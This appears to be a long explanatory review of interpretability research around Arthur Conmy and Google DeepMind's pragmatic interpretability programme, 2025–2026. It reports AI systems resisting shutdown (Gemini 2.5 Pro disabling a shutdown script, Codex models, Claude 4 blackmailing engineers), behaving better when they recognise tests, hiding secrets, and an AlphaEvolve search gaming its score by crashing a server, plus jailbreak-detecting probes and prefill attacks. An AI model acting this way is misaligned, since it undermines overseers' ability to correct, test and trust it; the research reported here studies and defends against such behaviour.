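The selected probe largely solved the problem of long prompts, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train on them. Probes that used only the maximum were less reliable. One caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

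The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and more than two-fifths of the rewritten ones. It missed only 2.41% of a list of existing jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). But Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The paper is inconsistent about whether probes beat language models. According to one passage, a variant of the selected probe outperformed all of them, but the results table gives that variant a weighted error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash. The ranking also depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. In an earlier version of the comparison, where a missed attack counted 1 instead of 5, the selected probe scored 0.88% and Flash 1.32%, but the probe missed about 70% of the rewritten attacks at that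 setting. The wide error bars better support the team's more cautious claim that the best probes are comparable to Flash.

So on accuracy alone, the 2025 baseline rule would not have favoured the probe over a prompted language model. The case for the probe depends on the post's point about counting costs. The team estimated that the probe was over 10,000 times cheaper than a language model.

It also combined the two in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and the language model checks only the prompts whose scores fall between two thresholds. If the language model checks 8% of prompts and every prompt costs the same, the cascade costs about 8% as much as running the language model on all of them. The team found a cascade with a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though again with wide error bars.

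Josh Engels, a co-author of the paper, drew a similar conclusion in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a team post from December 2025. He thought people who need to classify something should usually use a language model, and gave efficiency as the first reason for sometimes preferring a probe.

The team also tried to automate part of the research. It gave a basic attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, AlphaEvolve found a design that performed about as well as the team's own. The search used some long prompts to compare designs, which gave its probe a slight advantage over the others. In a related experiment on finding jailbreaks, the scoring counted a missing response as a success, so AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote prompts long enough to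 crash the server.

Google has since put probes for detecting cyberattack requests into public versions of Gemini, and the paper's findings informed that work. MATS lists Conmy among the core engineers who first added probes to Gemini. The deployment is the strongest evidence for the 2025 argument, because a method that uses a model's internals reached production within a year on a problem the post had named. The error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how many real attacks the deployed probes stop.

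### Comparing two models without knowing what to look for

Most safety tests check for behaviour that someone has already thought of. Model diffing instead looks for any systematic difference between two models, such as a new version and the one it replaces. The 2025 post had listed it as a possible project, but its authors were relatively pessimistic about using the kinds of autoencoders studied by then.

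Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested one of these autoencoder methods against a simpler alternative. Conmy was the project's main advisor. Both methods compared two models by their answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users, without looking inside either model. In the simpler method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar differences and had a model summarise each group. In the autoencoder method, a separate "reader" model processed all the answers, and the researchers looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

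The team then used a language model as a judge to test each proposed difference on 500 new prompts, measuring how often the difference appeared and, when it did, how often the proposal named the right model. For a model that others had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the claim that the model gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts.

Across three pairs of models, the methods did about equally well on these measures. The simpler method's descriptions, written by a language model, were usually more general. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the simpler method reported tables, while the autoencoder method reported more of the pipe and hyphen characters that form them. Only the simpler method detected that the model trained on financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.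 The autoencoder method was better at detecting small details, and it explicitly reported the Gemini preview's increased use of mathematical notation.

This was a draw on performance, but it still counts against the autoencoder method under the baseline rule.

Neither method solved the hardest case, a version of Gemma that researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. The model's answers to ordinary prompts almost never showed this, so the methods had almost nothing to detect. Kempf and colleagues thought access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

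### Getting a model to reveal a secret

In an earlier paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had tried looking inside models of this kind. Conmy and Sam Marks were joint main advisors. The team trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word. Another followed an instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text, and refused to decode it for the user. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a particular gender.

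A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The team told it what kind of secret to look for, which makes this an easier problem than model diffing. They measured how much different tools improved its guesses.

Some tools used only text. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a related attack, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. Other tools used the model's activations. The logit lens, for example, converts activations at a middle layer into a prediction of the next word, which can reveal a word that the model later suppresses. The team also used autoencoders to list the most informative active latents.

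On ordinary questions, the auditor guessed better in most settings with information from the model's activations than with the model's answer alone. As a control, the team tried the same information from the original models, which had no secrets. This generally didn't help, so the tools seem to have been detecting what the models with secrets had learned. The exception was the Base64 task, where the original model could already decode some of the text.

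The team compared the two kinds of tools on questions that asked for the secret directly. The text-only attacks did best, succeeding over 90% of the time on the gender and Base64 tasks. The tools that used activations did worse, though they usually beat the baseline. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves these tools little to read. No method worked well by itself on the secret word, although prefill attacks improved when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

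The activation tools had looked better in an earlier draft because the team had trained two of the models on small, narrow datasets, which left unusually clear traces of the secrets in the models' activations. For the revised version, the team mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the tools' advantage on the secret word disappeared.

These results favour the simpler attacks, but prefill attacks need a form of access that ordinary users don't always have. The secrets also came from a single round of fine-tuning, and a model that hid something more robustly might resist these attacks. The authors expected that secrets that developed more naturally would be harder to read from activations too.

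### Finding the important steps in written reasoning

In 2025 Conmy also worked on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The circuit methods of 2022 and 2023 explain how a model produces one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, each depending on the ones before it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead divided the reasoning into sentences and asked which ones affected the final answer.

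Conmy proposed the paper's main text-only method, which measures how much a given sentence affects the model's final answer. The researchers generate 100 continuations that include the sentence and another 100 from the point just before it. From the second group, they keep only those where the model writes something with a different meaning in place of the sentence. They then use KL divergence to measure how much the final answers differ between the two groups.

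In one example, the model must work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its early reasoning points to 20, since each of the five digits converts to four binary digits. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rises sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, does not detect this rise because the model has not yet done the calculation.

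Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally mattered more than those that carried out calculations. Similarly, the team found that certain attention heads inside the model focused on planning and checking sentences, but the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.22 on average). The main experiments used 20 pieces of one model's reasoning about ten maths problems, and Bogdan and colleagues called the work preliminary.

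## December 2025 to 2026: the pragmatic programme, its critics and the move to training

On 1 December 2025, eight members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Conmy, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that over the past year they had stopped aiming for a near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. Under their new approach, which they called pragmatic interpretability, they chose problems by how much a solution would contribute to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A companion post, which Conmy also co-signed, described the problems they thought most worth working on. Nanda is the first author of both posts and Conmy is third on the main one, so the arguments are the team's unless a passage credits Conmy.

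### From a safety goal to a simple method

The team starts a focused project with a "North Star", a goal that would leave people better prepared for AGI. Researchers can rarely test this goal directly because it usually concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. To check the choice, they ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had got closer to the goal. Reconstruction, the team's main measure of autoencoders in 2024, failed this check because no safety goal clearly depended on improving it.

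Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector could get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team advised researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to change the task when it stops tracking the goal.

Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. Steering means changing activations while the model runs. If v is a direction that stands for a concept, the researcher replaces an activation x with x + αv, where a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Under the applied team's baseline rule, researchers moved to another problem if their technique lost to the baseline, but in the pragmatic programme they keep the problem and use whatever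 method solves it.

The authors accepted that much of this was no longer mechanistic interpretability. They credited Conmy with articulating the definition they used, in which "mechanistic" work uses a model's internals and "interpretability" work aims at understanding.

| | Aims at understanding | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Explaining a circuit | Steering a model, or detecting misuse with probes |
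| Doesn't use internals | Reading written reasoning, prefill attacks | Most ordinary machine learning |

The team had concentrated on the top-left box and now wanted to work in any box except the bottom-right.

### An audit that needed the model's internals

The main post opens with Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it picked the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Nanda said this example had influenced his own thinking in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk he gave the next day.

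The obvious alternative is to write more realistic tests, but the model could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most low-effort ways to write them. Autoencoders did no better than ordinary steering, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to help when it worked on them in 2024.

The 8% figure is a rough estimate. Steering only partly removed the awareness, so the model may still have behaved better than it would have outside a test. The direction may also have included concepts related to misalignment, so that changing it caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team raised this possibility but thought it unlikely.

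### An investigation that didn't

In the second case, which was the team's own, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer, calling a command to get each one. The instructions warned that the computer would shut down after one of these calls, before the model had finished. The model could find and disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even when the prompt said "please let us shut you down".

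This looks like an AI protecting itself, and the team wanted to know whether it was or whether there was a harmless explanation. Applying complicated methods to such a large model would have been expensive, so they first read its written reasoning. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions and sometimes put the maths first. To test this, they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority. The model then complied every time, and the team stopped there without examining any activations.

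This explanation is more convincing than one based only on reading the transcripts, because its prediction about the changed prompt was correct. It may not apply to other models, though. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. The DeepMind team could not study those models' internals and could only speculate that models specialised for coding treat the script as a puzzle.

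The method also depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters. Conmy co-wrote a paper called *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. The problem may be growing. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, reading the reasoning will work in fewer cases, and researchers will need to study activations more often.

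### What incomplete explanations can do

The team thought interpretability had made real progress, but that its successes came from explanations that were useful but very incomplete. It believed that a network has some clear structure that drives much of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that matter for performance. Researchers had explained parts of the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. Larger autoencoders, for example, keep finding concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error. The team couldn't rule out that a near-complete explanation would become possible with more time, and wanted some people to keep trying. But it thought AGI might arrive fairly soon, so it looked for uses of interpretability that did not require a near-complete explanation.

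One use of interpretability is to investigate a single incident. If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or made a mistake, because they would respond very differently and might have to justify drastic action to other people. Such an investigation requires evidence about one action, which is much easier to get than proof that a model is aligned in general.

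The companion post also suggested using model diffing to find out what a safety technique had changed, and using probes, which take little compute, as a first layer of monitoring for sabotage or deception. Methods that use a model's internals might also detect sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs badly on a task.

The authors were also excited about using a model's internals during training. A developer can remove an unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't learn to rely on it. Another method adds the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards, which leaves the model with less reason to learn the trait itself. But the authors warned that any such method has to compete with "just get better data", which they called an extremely strong baseline.

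### The argument over curiosity

In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that choosing projects for their impact steers people away from important science. He said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and would have done even worse if they had considered only plans that produced results within ten years. Ngo thought much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the whole problem and settled for small improvements. He saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction, though a more principled one than most of his other examples.

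The authors had partly conceded this in advance. They wrote that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and that they disagreed among themselves about how much priority to give it. They argued that the next researcher to choose a project should probably be more pragmatic, because they thought curiosity-driven work already attracted more people than its value justified. They also suggested limiting exploration to a set period, often two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task on which the findings make a difference. Researchers could continue exploring after that if they made a deliberate decision to do so.

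This reply depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and the authors admitted they found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. Other commenters challenged Ngo's premise. One said that small improvements account for the vast majority of the world's progress. Another asked whether open-ended curiosity had also driven the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand intelligence, and that the field set this aside when it began to optimise for measurable results. He therefore saw the history of AI as a warning against what the team recommended.

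### Do contests with baselines crowd out understanding?

Yogesh makes a related objection in the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Interpretability work can teach people about a model or improve a measurable result, and it may do one without the other. Working with a model's internals is harder, but researchers who do it have to compete with simple methods that avoid this difficulty. Over time, only the projects that win these comparisons survive, and people stop asking what they learned.

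Yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method from Anthropic that trains a language model to describe activations in words. Anthropic warned that the descriptions can include things the activations don't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description. Yogesh therefore doubts that the method offers real understanding or safe monitoring. These limitations are serious, but the example doesn't show that competition with baselines caused them.

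The closest reply in the DeepMind post is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. If researchers think they know how a model works, they can predict what an intervention will do and check. Such projects need to make surprising correct predictions, and only projects that propose a new method have to beat baselines. This answers the claim that the two aims can't coexist. But the authors also thought that most interpretability work relevant to safety contributes methods, so in practice most projects would still have to compete with baselines, which is what worries Yogesh.

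### Was the outcome foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course publicly when most people do so quietly. But he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety because he was sceptical of it, and he blamed its long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship".

Hendrycks expressed his doubts early, but the team's account of its own work suggests that the details were harder to foresee. The team had been wrong about sparse probes, and it said that without practical tests it would have struggled to conclude confidently that autoencoders deserved less investment. No one could have predicted from a general doubt about interpretability that steering would help with the Sonnet 4.5 audit while autoencoders added nothing to it.

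### A case for returning to individual neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the assumption that had led researchers to autoencoders. Cammarata helped found the study of circuits in image models and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and that people can study a network's own neurons without training a second network to untangle them.

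The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a concept for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the concept there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

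He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. People could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer, but 99 to 100% of those in the new version's. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

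Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated things developed in small steps. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

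An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but models, tools and standards have changed since then, so that figure is not directly comparable with the new ones. He also says that the new percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

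If Cammarata is right, the weak results of autoencoders are weaker evidence against interpretability as a whole than many people concluded. The December 2025 posts came too early to answer him, but their authors had already said they would welcome an ambitious method that demonstrably worked on an important proxy task. Readable neurons would not be enough for that, because a person also has to work out how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. Even after studying a single attention head closely, Conmy and his co-authors could not say exactly when it would become active.

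### Conmy's talks and a change of subject

Conmy's statements from this period are brief. In the abstract of a Cambridge talk in May 2025, Conmy (2025) wrote that research on circuits could uncover influences on a model's behaviour that people could not simply infer from its prompts and outputs. But he added that mechanistic interpretability had "thus far underperformed" on well-defined real-world tasks, such as detecting harmful intent.

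He returned to Cambridge on 3 March 2026 to give a lecture, *Mechanistic Interpretability - Progress and Limits*. According to the abstract, it would cover recent uses in deployed AI products and discuss which problems call for mechanistic interpretability and which might be better left to other methods as systems become more capable. The wording is milder than before, but the abstract gives no overall verdict, so it is little evidence that he had changed his mind. Between the two talks, his team's probes were deployed in Gemini. They detect harmful requests, a task much like the one on which he had said the field underperformed, but they don't explain how the model works.

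By 2 June 2026, Conmy described his job on his homepage as "post-training to better align Gemini" and referred to his "early influential work" on interpretability in the past tense. Post-training is the stage when developers shape how a model behaves, after it has learned from large amounts of text. On 24 June he announced on X that he was joining Anthropic, where he wanted to find fixes for the root causes of misalignment. The move is weaker evidence of his opinion of interpretability than his explicit judgements in 2025.

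### Explaining how a preference spreads through numbers

He also continued to co-write interpretability papers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model can pick up a preference from another model's seemingly unrelated output. For example, a "teacher" model is told "You love cats" and writes sequences of numbers, from which the researchers remove anything that refers to cats. A "student" copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those numbers, then starts to name cats as its favourite animal. Conmy was the fourth of five authors.

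The team compared two average changes in activations:

v_teacher = activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction

v_student = activations after fine-tuning − activations before fine-tuning

The two directions became closely aligned during training. When the researchers removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along v_student in a trained student removed more than half the effect. So a single direction accounts for most of the preference, and the student learns to imitate it.

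The explanation also predicts which preferences will spread. Across 16 animals, the better v_teacher worked for steering the original model, the more strongly the student usually picked up the preference (a correlation of 0.75 in one model). For four animals, steering had no effect, and the students did not learn those preferences either. The December post had recommended this kind of test of understanding. The work also concerns a practical problem in training, because a developer who reads the data would find nothing wrong with it. The effect appeared when the team used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when it trained the whole model.

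### "Teaching Claude Why"

In his June posts, Conmy praised a study of alignment training that Anthropic had published the month before. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to fix a failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They suspected that the safety training had relied too heavily on ordinary conversations. In situations it did not cover, a model might fall back on what it had learned from text earlier in training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

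The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
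| More of the same explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because the training data differed so much from the test. In the data, the user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained this way also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have, and without that step the rate was 19%.

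In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Training directly on the test scenarios can hide a problem without fixing it. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, the model in the evaluation-awareness audit, this way. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. The results on unfamiliar tests are therefore more important than the low numbers in the table.

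The study is a strong example of the "better data" baseline that the December posts had warned interpretability researchers about. Kutasov and colleagues diagnosed a cause and changed the training to address it, relying mostly on behavioural tests. But they did not fully understand why some of the methods worked, which limits how well they can predict the effects on other models. They also didn't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat for rewards. They named mechanistic interpretability as one of several ways to fill the gaps.

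Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved closer to this kind of work. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour and tries to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.
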